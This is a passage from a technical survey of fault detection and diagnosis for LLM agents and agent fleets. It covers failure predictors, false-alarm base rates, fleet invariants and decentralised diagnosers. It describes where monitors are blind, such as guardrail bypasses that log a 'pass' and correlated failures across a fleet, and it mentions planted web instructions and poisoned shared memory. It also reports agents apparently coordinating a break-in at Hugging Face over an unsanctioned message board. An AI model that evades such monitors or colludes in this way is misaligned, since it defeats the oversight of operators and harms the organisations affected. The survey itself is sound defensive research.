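These checks come closest to the tolerant rule because they raise an alarm only when the records are inconsistent with a correct run. But someone must know in advance what a correct run requires, and many tasks have no total to recalculate and no fixed list of necessary calls.

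### Predicting failure from the final result

A detector can also learn from failed runs. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to estimate, after each step, the risk that a run will fail. The runs came from four benchmarks in which agents browse websites, serve customers, use prepared skills or work in a terminal. Each benchmark's verifier labeled the runs by whether the agent had completed the task, so the labels cover failures of any kind but don't record what went wrong or when.

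PrefixGuard caught between 56% and 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. Its threshold was calibrated on a separate set of successful runs to keep the false-alarm rate within 10%. This limit holds only on average, so the rate in a particular test can be higher.

Huang and colleagues also converted what the network had learned into small automata, which averaged 5 to 32 states depending on the setting. Like a diagnoser, these automata follow a run from state to state. But their states group histories with a similar risk of failure instead of separating healthy from faulty behaviour, so an agent can be in a high-risk state without having done anything wrong.

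### Naming the fault

To repair an agent, an operator also needs to know what went wrong. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, tested whether LLMs can work this out from the log. They ran five applications in which several agents cooperate, for example to write a book or evaluate job applicants. They introduced one of ten faults into each of 250 runs, such as a broken tool, a 15-second delay or a guardrail that lets through a request it should block. The resulting collection, AgentChaosBench, also includes 25 runs without a fault. Its labels come from the program that introduced the faults.

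Five LLMs then read the logs. DeepSeek-v4-pro, the only frontier model among them, had a correct first choice for 24.8% of the faulty runs, compared with about 9% for guessing. It gave false alarms on three of the 25 healthy runs. When the researchers repeated the test, its first choice changed in 48% of cases, although its overall accuracy hardly changed.

A model that labels a slow tool as a slow agent has still detected a fault, so the 24.8% is not a detection rate. But the results for each fault type show where the log gives too little information. DeepSeek-v4-pro included the correct type among its top three choices in 24 of 25 cases of a broken tool but in only one of 25 cases of a bypassed guardrail.

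A broken tool leaves an error message, but a bypassed guardrail leaves the same "pass" as a genuine approval. Recognising the bypass requires knowing that the guardrail should have rejected the request. Zhang, Li and colleagues also gave some of the models a healthy run of the same task for comparison. For oversized tool responses, this added 55 percentage points to the share of cases in which Qwen3-14B had the correct fault type among its first three choices. The healthy run didn't help with bypassed guardrails, because it showed a "pass" too.

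### How many alarms are real

Suppose ten of an agent's 10,000 runs are faulty. A detector that catches 90% of faults and gives false alarms on 1% of healthy runs will flag nine of the faulty runs and about 100 of the 9,990 healthy ones. Only nine of its roughly 109 alarms, or about 8%, are real.

In general, if r is the share of runs that are faulty, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then:

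share of alarms that are real = r · d / (r · d + (1 − r) · f)

If 1,000 of 10,000 runs were faulty, the same detector would raise 900 real alarms and 90 false ones, so 91% of its alarms would be real. A detector can therefore work well for common problems, such as failed tasks, and badly for rare ones, such as attacks.

The next table applies the formula to the measured rates, again assuming ten faulty runs in 10,000. The tests used different agents and faults, so the table doesn't rank the detectors.

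| Detector and test | Faults caught, of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five formal rules, AgentDojo | 7.0 | 2,924 | 0.2% |
| CUSUM monitor, real runs | 5.4 | 1,744 | 0.3% |
| PrefixGuard, if it meets its 10% target | 5.6–9.3 | 999 | 0.6–0.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 5.5 | 519 | 1% |
| Skynet, all anomalies | 8.9 | 89 | 9% |

Zhang, Yu and colleagues report that 99.3% of Skynet's alarms in the combined test were real. But 59% of the runs in that test were anomalous, so the result is weak evidence of what share of alarms would be real for an agent that rarely fails.

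For half the alarms to be real in this example, a detector that catches 90% of faults would need a false alarm rate of about 0.09%. Showing with 95% confidence that its rate is that low would take about 3,300 healthy runs with no false alarms. Most of these studies used far fewer. Skynet raised about five false alarms in 562 runs, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.4% and 2%, even if future runs resemble those in the test. The simple checks that flagged none of 64 healthy runs could still have a false alarm rate of more than 4%.

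A second check of the flagged runs can reduce false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first detector and its mistakes are independent of the first's, about eight real alarms and one false one remain of the original 109. The improvement is likely to be smaller in practice, because two detectors that read the same log may both flag the same unusual but healthy runs.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, recommend using detectors to rank runs for human review when failures are rare, much as probabilities can order a diagnoser's review queue. A tolerant diagnoser with a correct model has a false alarm rate of zero, so it avoids the base-rate problem, but none of the detectors in the table has that guarantee.

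### Detection delay

A test can count an alarm as a success even when it comes too late. On AgentDojo, the formal rules fired before the last harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks and at that call in another 17.7%. The early alarms typically came only one tool call ahead. On STAC, the rules fired before the harmful step in 11.8% of attacks and at that step in 61.5%.

A harness that checks each call before carrying it out could act on all these alarms, since it could still block the last call. An out-of-band monitor reads each call after the agent has made it, so only alarms raised before the last call could help it prevent the attack. With these alarms, the harness could stop about 73% of the attacks in STAC, and the out-of-band monitor about 12%.

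Accumulating evidence takes time, so it helps more when a run continues long after a fault starts. Dubey compared the CUSUM monitor with a simpler one that ignores earlier steps. The CUSUM monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when at most three steps followed the start of the fault, and 40 points higher when nine or more did. Neither monitor can detect a fault in time if it causes irreversible damage at the first step.

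PrefixGuard lets its operator choose how far ahead to predict failures. When Huang and colleagues trained it to predict further ahead, its warnings came earlier, but it caught fewer failures on some benchmarks. Two older methods caught at least 81% of the failed runs on three of the four benchmarks, but most of their warnings came just before the run ended. Their detection rates alone would therefore make them look much more useful than they were.

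### Repeated alarms

The number of alarms also depends on what a study counts. On AgentDojo, more than one of the five rules fired in some successful attacks, so counting each rule separately gives 1,677 detections from only 1,354 runs. The office agent's sound diagnoser keeps its alarm on from the fetch to the send, which should count as one alarm, not two.

The false alarm rate per run can be much higher than the rate per step. If a detector has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, independently of the other steps, it will flag about 40% of healthy 50-step runs. Dubey's threshold avoids this problem for runs of similar length because it is based on the highest sum in each whole run. But if agents work on much longer tasks, the sum can pass the threshold at more steps, so the false alarm rate can rise.

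A single defect can also set off the same alarm in every run. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) monitored an early version of an agent system that examines documents for financial audits. In 220 runs, their monitors produced 10,210 low-severity findings, about 46 per run. Most reflected defects within individual stages of the system, which recurred in much the same way from run to run. The researchers used fixed rules to log these findings automatically and sent people only 243 others, which were more serious.

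Grouping alarms by cause would make such a list much shorter, but it shouldn't hide a new fault behind a familiar one. That could easily have happened in this system. The researchers had planted errors in some of the documents, but the system's own defects were so prominent that the monitors' results looked the same for those documents as for clean ones.

### Artificial faults

Artificial faults are useful because researchers know what they introduced and when, but they can be easier to detect than natural ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues compared every faulty run in AgentChaosBench with a healthy run of the same task. If a fault hadn't left the expected sign in the log, they corrected how they introduced it. This makes the labels reliable, but it also means the benchmark contains few faults that leave no sign.

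Dubey also studied failures that arose on their own. To get more of them, Dubey made the LLM's output more varied, and 11 of 30 runs failed. In seven the agent stopped without an answer, in three it invented figures, and in one it mixed in unsupported material. The CUSUM monitor caught only one of the three runs with invented figures and missed all seven silent stops. A five-line program that checks whether the last step is empty or only a tool call found all seven.

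Eleven failures are too few to estimate a detection rate, but they show that a monitor's success with artificial loops and broken tools is weak evidence that it will detect an agent that stops quietly. For a belief-set diagnoser to detect such stops, the designer would have to include stopping in the state model and give the diagnoser a record of it, such as an event for the end of each run.

### Labels and shortcuts

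Even real failures can make a detector look better than it is if they differ from successes in some trivial way. Naagarajan and Streif studied 660 runs of customer service agents for an airline or a shop. Only 64 runs succeeded, meaning that they ended with the database in the correct state.

The number of steps alone gave an AUROC of 0.716, because failed runs tended to be longer. A detector that used the LLM's internal activity reached 0.787, well above the 0.5 expected by chance but only 0.071 above step count alone. Its AUROC fell to 0.679 when the researchers removed the effect of run length. An outside diagnoser usually can't read this internal activity.

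The results also depended on which LLM played the customer. With the same agent, a detector based on the text of the conversation had an AUROC of 0.805 when GPT-4o played the customer and 0.547 when a different model did. The detector had apparently relied on the way GPT-4o wrote the customer's messages. A judge based on another LLM called 99% of all runs failures and ranked them no better than chance.

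Deciding where a run went wrong is harder still. On the benchmarks that Naagarajan and Streif examined, a program that always names the last step is right in 67% to 96% of cases. They also replayed all 596 failed runs in their own data to find the step after which the agent could no longer succeed, and only 66 runs had such a step. In the others, the agent gave up while it could still have completed the task, so by convention the label marks the point where it gave up. This affects measurements of detection delay, which depend on when the fault began.

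An agent can also break a rule and still reach a correct final result. Huang and colleagues checked a retail agent's runs against five rules for using its tools and found violations in 21 of 265 runs that the benchmark counted as successful. If a detector had flagged one of these violations, the test would have counted it as a false alarm.

A detector's error rates can be compared with a diagnoser's only if both use the same definition of a fault. In the office agent's model, a leak is a fault even if the user gets a perfect answer, while an honest failure to find a web page is not. A benchmark that judges only the final answer would count the failure to find the page as a fault, but not the leak.

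## Checking conditions over a whole fleet

So far, the diagnoser has watched one running copy of an agent. A company may run hundreds of copies at once, and some faults exist only in the way the copies act together. An instance is one running copy, the fleet is all the copies together, and a fleet invariant is a condition that must hold over the whole fleet at every moment. Here are three examples:

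| Fleet invariant | How the fleet can break it | What the diagnoser has to track |
|---|---|---|
| At most one instance holds the deployment lock | Two instances release different versions of the same software at once | The number of holders |
| The instances together spend at most 1,000 euros a day | Each instance stays within its own limit, but the total is too high | The sum of all payments |
| No two instances approve each other's changes | Each change has an approval, but nobody independent has looked at either | Who approved whose change |

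In all three cases, every instance can look healthy to a diagnoser that reads only that instance's records. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives a similar example from finance, where a firm must keep its advisers' knowledge of pending deals from its traders. An advisory agent reads confidential data about a deal, then delegates a task to a trading agent, whose answer may contain related information. The advisory agent now holds material from both sides of the barrier between advisers and traders, although neither agent has broken its own rules.

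In the July break-in at Hugging Face, both the agents' individual runs and their coordination mattered. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents coordinated the break-in over several days on an unsanctioned message board. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), the agents pursued goals that they could not have achieved individually.

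### Joint states

A joint state lists the state of every instance. A fleet invariant allows some joint states and forbids the others. Both alarm rules therefore still work if the belief set contains joint states and the forbidden ones replace the faulty ones. Unlike a leak, a violation can end, for example when one of two lock holders releases the lock. If the operator also wants to know about past violations, the designer has to add a label to the joint state that records them, as Sampath and colleagues did for faults.

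The difficulty is again exponential growth, since N office agents have 6ᴺ joint states. For N = 100, that number has 78 digits, so no computer can list all the states.

Often it doesn't have to. If the instances don't influence each other and every record names its instance, the joint belief set consists of all combinations of the individual ones:

B = B₁ × B₂ × … × B_N

The diagnoser can then store the N individual sets instead of writing out the combinations. A thousand office agents need 6,000 bits, six for each. But this shortcut fails when a record gives information about several instances without naming one, or when one instance can change the state of another.

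### Counting instances in each state

If all instances follow the same state model, the diagnoser can count how many are in each state and forget which ones they are. For the office agent, it stores six numbers that add up to N. With k states, the number of possible combinations is the binomial coefficient

(N + k − 1 choose k − 1)

which for k = 6 grows roughly with the fifth power of N:

| Instances | Joint states | Combinations of counts |
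|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60,466,176 | 3,003 |
| 100 | about 6.5 × 10⁷⁷ | 96,560,646 |
| 1,000 | about 1.4 × 10⁷⁷⁸ | about 8.5 × 10¹² |

This method, called counting abstraction, also works with records that don't name an instance. When an anonymous send appears in the log, either one instance has moved from A to S or one has moved from D to L. The diagnoser updates the counts for whichever move is possible, and keeps both results if both are.

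Counts are enough for the deployment lock, because the invariant only limits the number of holders. For mutual approvals, the diagnoser has to store who approved whom, because two instances that have each approved a change could have approved each other's changes or those of two other instances. This check takes little computation. When instance 4 approves a change by instance 9, the diagnoser only has to look up whether 9 has already approved one by 4.

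Counting also loses information that could help later. If the counts show one instance in S and one in L, the operator knows that there has been a leak but not which instance to stop. Losing the names can also limit what the diagnoser can infer about hidden events. Suppose instance 1 can send a file at any time, while instance 2 has no permission to send and can send only after an attacker has diverted it. If the log identifies the sender, a send by instance 2 proves the diversion. If the diagnoser treats both events as "send", it can't tell from a send whether the diversion happened.

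Masopust (2026), in *Deciding Relabeling Observation Consistency in Multi-Agent Discrete-Event Systems*, studies this loss in supervisors that control groups of identical machines. Such a supervisor gives matching events of different machines the same name and uses one template for the whole group, so its size doesn't depend on the number of machines. Renaming keeps the necessary information if every hidden history that seems possible in the template is also possible in the real system with the same original observations. Masopust proves that checking this condition is PSPACE-complete, and that renaming is safe for every system only when there are no hidden events or no two observable events receive the same name. An anonymous log of office agents satisfies neither condition, so its designer would have to check the particular model.

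His supervisors stay safe when the condition fails, because they only become stricter than necessary. In a diagnoser, the corresponding loss would enlarge the belief set and have the same consequences as any other approximation from above.

### Count intervals

Many invariants limit how many instances may be in a certain state. For these, the diagnoser doesn't need the full list of possible counts, only the smallest and largest possible number. Let F be the set of states to be counted. The smallest number is m, and the largest is M:

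m = number of instances with Bᵢ ⊆ F

M = number of instances with Bᵢ ∩ F ≠ ∅

m is the number of instances whose possible states are all in F, and M is the number with at least one possible state in F. These definitions assume that no belief set is empty, so the diagnoser must report instances with unmodelled behaviour separately. If the invariant allows at most c instances in F, the tolerant fleet diagnoser raises an alarm when m > c and the sound one when M > c.

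Suppose a company lets its office agents keep running as long as at most four have leaked a file. Three instances have belief set {L}, five have {S, L}, and the rest certainly haven't sent anything. F contains only L, because an instance in D has not leaked a file yet.

| Instances | Belief set of each | Fewest leaks | Most leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | {L} | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | {S, L} | 0 | 5 |
| all others | does not contain L | 0 | 0 |
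| whole fleet | | 3 | 8 |

The number of leaks is between 3 and 8. The sound diagnoser raises an alarm because the number could be above the limit of 4. The tolerant one does not, because the number could be as low as 3.

The interval is also more informative than either alarm. An operator who sees "3 to 8" knows that the company has already lost at least three files and that asking five users could show how many of the other five are lost. If the interval were "0 to 8", the same sound alarm would be much less urgent.

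The diagnoser checks a shared spending limit in the same way, except that it adds amounts instead of counting instances. Small uncertainties therefore add up in a large fleet. If damaged records show only that each of 20 instances spent between 40 and 60 euros, the total is between 800 and 1,200. With a limit of 1,000 euros, the sound diagnoser raises an alarm because the total could exceed the limit. The company's bank could remove this uncertainty by reporting the total spent from the account.

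### Records that name no instance

An anonymous record can settle the question for the leaks too. Suppose every approved send now produces exactly one receipt within a minute, and the mail gateway logs receipts without naming the instance. A minute after the last of the five uncertain sends, the records are complete and contain exactly two receipts for them.

Two of the five sends were therefore approved and the other three were leaks. With the three certain leaks, the total is six, which exceeds the fleet's limit of four, so the tolerant diagnoser raises an alarm too. But it can't identify three of the six leaking instances, because the belief set of each of the five uncertain instances is still {S, L}.

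The joint belief set shows why. Before the diagnoser used the receipts, the five instances had 2⁵ = 32 possible joint states, and in six of these the fleet had no more than four leaks. The two receipts leave only the ten states in which exactly two of the five instances are in S. All ten have three leaks among the five instances, but each instance is in S in four of them and in L in the other six.

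A diagnoser that stores only the individual belief sets can't reach this conclusion. It must also store the condition "exactly two of these five are in S" and use it when computing the interval. Simple arithmetic is enough for a few such conditions. If many conditions cover overlapping groups of instances, the diagnoser can use a solver to find the smallest and largest possible number of leaks.

The conclusion depends on complete records, which are harder to get from several sources. If one receipt might be missing, there could have been three approved sends and only five leaks, which is still too many. If two might be missing, the number of leaks could be anywhere from four to six, so the tolerant diagnoser must not report a fault.

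The operator can know that the fleet has broken a limit without knowing which instances to stop. Stopping all five uncertain instances would also stop two healthy ones. If the harness can pause all five, the operator can ask their users whether they gave approval. Once two confirm that they did, the other three must be the leaks.

### False alarms in a large fleet

Running many diagnosers multiplies the opportunities for false alarms. If each of N instances has a probability f of a false alarm on a given day, and the instances are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in the fleet is:

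1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

If each diagnoser has a false alarm rate of f = 0.1% per day, the daily chance of at least one false alarm in the fleet is about 10% for 100 instances and 63% for 1,000. A company that stopped the whole fleet of 1,000 at any alarm would stop it without cause on almost two days out of three. To keep the daily chance at 5% for 1,000 instances, each diagnoser would need a false alarm rate of about 0.005% per day. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 58,000 healthy instance-days without a false alarm. The problem is worse when faults are rare, because most alarms are then false.

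A company could instead stop the fleet only if at least five instances raise an alarm on the same day. With 1,000 independent instances, false alarms would then stop the fleet on about 0.4% of days. An attack on a single instance would not stop the fleet under this rule, so the company should still stop or review any instance that raises an alarm.

A tolerant diagnoser with a correct model and complete records avoids this problem, because if none of the thousand diagnosers ever gives a false alarm, the fleet has no false alarms. Under the sound rule, though, if 100 of the 1,000 office agents are between a fetch and a reply at any time, the alarm "some instance may be faulty" is always on. The count interval, "between 0 and 100 instances may be faulty", at least shows when the number of possibly faulty instances is unusually high.

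### Why instances are not independent

The calculation above treats the instances as independent. But they usually share the same LLM, prompt, tools and state model, so a single change can affect all of them.

For example, after an update, the agents might delete a temporary file, a transition missing from the model that a tolerant diagnoser wrongly diagnoses as an attack. That one missing transition would then cause a false alarm at every approved send in the fleet. In the extreme case, where the instances give false alarms either all together or not at all, a rate of 0.1% per instance means a 0.1% chance of 1,000 false alarms on the same day. The average is still one false alarm per day, as with independent instances, but the operator sees none on most days and 1,000 on the others.

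This means that many simultaneous alarms can all be false, so they don't prove an attack. If 1,000 instances were independent, each with a daily false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the chance of 20 or more false alarms in one day would be less than one in 10¹⁸. But if half of the 0.1% comes from updates that confuse all the diagnosers at once, such a day comes about once in 2,000 days. Before stopping everything, the operator should check whether something in the fleet has just changed.

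Real faults can also have a common cause. An instruction planted on a popular web page may divert every instance that reads it. Let p be the probability that an instance is faulty and ρ the correlation between any two instances. The variance of the faulty share of the fleet is:

p(1 − p) · [ρ + (1 − ρ) / N]

If instances are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance shrinks towards 0 as the fleet grows. If ρ is positive, the variance never falls below p(1 − p)ρ. For 1,000 instances with a fault probability of 1%, the standard deviation of the faulty share is about 0.3 percentage points if they are independent and about 3 if ρ is 0.1. Adding more instances would hardly reduce the standard deviation in the correlated case.

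Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, develop a more elaborate model of such risks for banks. They work for the Federal Reserve but write in their own names. In their model, adding agents to a fleet doesn't dilute the risk they share by depending on the same foundation model, and there is a similar limit on what monitoring programs can detect together. They conclude that detection can't reduce the risk of irreversible, system-wide harm, and recommend limiting how many agents depend on the same foundation model.

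The conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports for real fleets. It rests partly on the assumption that a review can't intercept an irreversible action, which fits an out-of-band diagnoser but not a harness that holds a payment until someone approves it. The paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative, but its basic point about shared models is sound and also applies to checkers. If three reviewing agents each miss 10% of faults independently, all three will miss about one fault in 1,000. If they run on the same LLM and miss the same faults, using three is no better than using one.

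Faults in several instances can also have a common cause. Once it is certain that one instance has followed an instruction from a web page, every other instance that has read the page deserves an immediate review, even if its records look ordinary. This requires the log to contain the page's address, not just the event "fetch".

### Several diagnosers with partial views

A single diagnoser that reads every record in the fleet may not be practical. Different teams or suppliers may run the instances, privacy rules may keep logs in separate places, and copying everything to one server takes bandwidth. The alternative is decentralised diagnosis, in which several local diagnosers each read some of the records.

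In the simplest arrangement, the local diagnosers don't communicate with each other. Each one reports to a coordinator when it is certain of a fault, and the coordinator raises an alarm at the first report. Basilio and Lafortune explain in *Robust codiagnosability of discrete event systems* that the coordinator needs no model of the system. A fault is codiagnosable if at least one local diagnoser always becomes certain of it within a bounded delay.

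Suppose one local diagnoser reads the office agent's harness log, which contains fetches, replies and sends, and another reads the operating system's log of deletions. The leak is codiagnosable because the second diagnoser can be certain of it at the first wipe. The harness diagnoser can never be certain, because after the send the agent can go on deleting files or receiving receipts without adding a line to the harness log, and the diagnoser's belief set stays at {S, L}.

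The fleet therefore depends entirely on the deletion log. Basilio and Lafortune call a fault robustly codiagnosable if the remaining diagnosers can still detect it after one or more of them have failed permanently. If the deletion log's diagnoser fails, the others cannot detect the leak, so the leak is not robustly codiagnosable. A second, independent record of deletions, perhaps from the file server, would solve the problem.

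Bollig, Függer and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past*, connect this arrangement with what each observer can know. Their lemma states that a decentralised diagnoser with delay d exists exactly if, after every fault, at least one observer comes to know of it within d steps. In the notation used above, with K₁ for what observer 1 knows and F≤d for "within d steps", the condition for n observers is:

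G(β → F≤d (K₁Oβ ∨ K₂Oβ ∨ … ∨ KₙOβ))

The proof is the same as for a single diagnoser with delay d, except that each observer raises its own alarm as soon as its observations establish that the fault has occurred.

The lemma has several conditions:

- The system has a finite model.
- Each observer remembers all its own observations and can count the steps of the system, even those in which it sees nothing.
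- No local diagnoser may ever give a false alarm.
- One local alarm is enough for the whole system.

The lemma doesn't cover observers without a common clock, such as the office agent's diagnoser, and it doesn't make the condition easy to check. Bollig and colleagues prove that checking formulas of this general kind is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially. Faster tests exist for codiagnosability itself.

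The last two conditions also exclude many fleet invariants. Suppose one local diagnoser reads instance 4's log and another reads instance 9's. Instance 4 approves a change by 9, and 9 approves one by 4. Each log contains only one of the approvals, which would be normal without the other. Neither diagnoser can identify the violation from its own log, so by the lemma no arrangement of this kind can detect it, although the two logs together prove it.

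### Combining partial answers

The two diagnosers can still detect the violation if the coordinator combines their answers differently. Each sends 1 if its own instance has approved a change by the other instance, and 0 otherwise. The coordinator raises an alarm only if both send 1. Neither message is itself an alarm, so the rule against local false alarms no longer applies. The coordinator's alarm is correct because each diagnoser can establish alone whether its own instance has approved such a change.

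The coordinator's rule here is AND, whereas a rule that raises an alarm after any single report is OR. Another possible rule applies when exactly one of two instances must be on duty at all times. Each local diagnoser reports whether its instance is on duty, and the coordinator raises an alarm if the two reports match. If one diagnoser reverses its report, the coordinator's rule becomes XOR, which gives 1 exactly when its two inputs differ.

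For AND and OR, there are algorithms that take any model and decide whether suitable local diagnosers exist. Their running time is polynomial in the number of states but exponential in the number of observers. For XOR, *Decentralized Decision-Making for Finite-State Systems over Finite Alphabets is Undecidable* (Yin, 2026) proves that no algorithm can decide this for every model, even when the models are finite and have only two observers, each sending one bit to a coordinator with no memory. The result covers fault diagnosis with a bounded delay and no false alarms.

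The proof uses the puzzle of deciding whether a finite list of replacements can turn one given word into another. Each replacement works in both directions. For example, if "ab" and "ba" can replace each other, "abc" can become "bac". It has been known since 1947 that no algorithm can solve all such puzzles.

For any puzzle, Yin constructs a system that shows each observer a word. There are three kinds of run:

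1. Both observers see the same word, and the correct answer is 0. With XOR, they must send equal bits, so they have to assign the same bit to every word.
2. The observers see two words that differ by one replacement, and the correct answer is again 0. Both words must therefore have the same bit, and so must all words that a chain of replacements can connect.
3. One observer sees the starting word of the puzzle, the other sees the target word, and the correct answer is 1. These two words must have different bits.

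All three requirements can be met only if no chain of replacements connects the two words. A program that could always tell whether suitable observers exist could therefore solve every puzzle of this kind, and no program can do that.

The argument fails for AND because a result of 0 doesn't force the two bits to be equal. It also fails for OR, because a result of 0 forces both bits to be 0 for every word, so the third kind of run could never produce a 1.

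The theorem is about designing diagnosers in general, so a particular case can still be easy, such as the two instances on duty, where the right messages are obvious. The theorem also places no limit on the local diagnosers' memory. If the designer sets a limit, a computer can in principle try every possible diagnoser, though this may take far too long.

Yin also discusses earlier work in which each observer could send its entire history to the coordinator. The question was undecidable even then, because separate histories don't show the order in which events from different logs occurred. A single diagnoser that has all the records in order can use the two-copy test, which takes polynomial time. A company can therefore avoid the problem by bringing its logs together and putting them in a reliable common order. For most fleets, this is more worthwhile than designing a rule for combining partial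 answers.

### Shared state in fleet governance

Several proposals from 2026 collect information about the whole fleet in one place. In the framework of Kaptein and colleagues, a policy engine evaluates every proposed action with functions of the form:

πⱼ(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here πⱼ is the estimated probability that the proposed action s* would violate policy j. A is the agent, P is the sequence of its steps so far, and Σ is a state shared by the whole organization. This state is a ledger of the most sensitive data each task has accessed, the information barriers it has touched and the tasks that agents have delegated to each other. The advisory agent's violation can't be found from that agent's steps alone, so the rule for it needs Σ.

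The engine combines the policies into a single score:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)…

Kaptein and colleagues call v the probability of at least one violation. That is correct if the violations are independent, but policies often depend on the same fact. If two policies each give a 50% chance of violation because the same file may be confidential, the true probability of at least one violation may be 50%, while the formula gives 75%. Kaptein and colleagues do warn that many low scores can add up. Fifty policies at 2% each give 64%, which could block an action that no single policy would block.

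A budget B limits the expected number of tasks across the fleet that end in a violation. This number is the sum of each task's probability of violation, even if the tasks aren't independent, but it doesn't show whether violations happen together. A budget of 0.1 allows a 1 in 10 chance of one violation, or a 1 in 10,000 chance of 1,000 simultaneous violations. A company that fears the second case also needs a limit on the number of simultaneous violations.

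The framework is conceptual and has no experiments. Two of its three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, which develops the reference implementation. In that implementation, policy scores indicate severity and are not yet calibrated as probabilities. Its shared state is eventually consistent, so an update may take a moment to reach every part of the system. Kaptein and colleagues concede that the system may miss violations when many agents act at once.

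For example, a fleet with a spending limit of 1,000 euros has spent 950, and two instances each propose a payment of 40. If both checks read the ledger before either payment is recorded, both succeed and the total rises to 1,030. The usual solution is to check the limit and reserve the amount in one indivisible operation, so that the second check reads a total of 990 and rejects the payment. Checking and acquiring a deployment lock must also be one indivisible operation. Enforcing such invariants this way is better than diagnosing violations afterwards, and the diagnoser is better used to look for instances that bypass the check.

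*OpenAgentFlow* (2026) also puts a shared layer in the path of the agents' actions. Agents built with different software use the same policy table, audit log and record of where data came from. In a test of 300 cases, it handled 282 correctly and blocked about 95% of the actions it should have blocked. A version of AgentSpec, a language for writing rules about single agents, handled 279 correctly when given the session history. That difference is too small to show that the shared layer makes better decisions. Its main advantage is that it maintains the shared history itself, so nobody has to assemble one for each agent framework.

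*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) defines a common way for agents to report states such as "rate-limited", "quota exhausted" or "under review". It keeps an append-only history of state changes without recording the content of the agents' messages. These reports could let a fleet diagnoser observe events that would otherwise be hidden and detect early that a shared budget is running out. The diagnoser should check these reports, like any statement by an agent, against records from the harness or the payment provider before it removes a faulty state from the belief set.

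Agents may also share a memory, which can spread a fault. If one office agent saves a planted instruction as a note, others may follow it without fetching the web page it came from. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) treats such memory as a distributed-systems problem. The system has to control who can read each entry, handle contradictory or outdated entries, and trace each one to its source. The office agent's designer should treat reading an entry from outside the company like a fetch, with the same move to state E. If an entry's source is unknown, a sound diagnoser has to assume that the entry may have come from outside.

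*MemMux* (2026) monitors and controls fleets of coding agents that run in parallel. Its conditions cover whether new agents can be admitted, what resources agents occupy, and whether unsaved work is preserved before an agent is terminated. Monitoring is meant to use at most 2% of processor time with ten agents. The tests used simple stand-in programs instead of LLMs so that every run would be identical. In early tests, these programs finished before there was a fleet to observe, so the experimenters had to keep them running together artificially. The tests can therefore show whether the monitoring program manages processes correctly, but not whether it would detect unplanned coordination among LLM agents.
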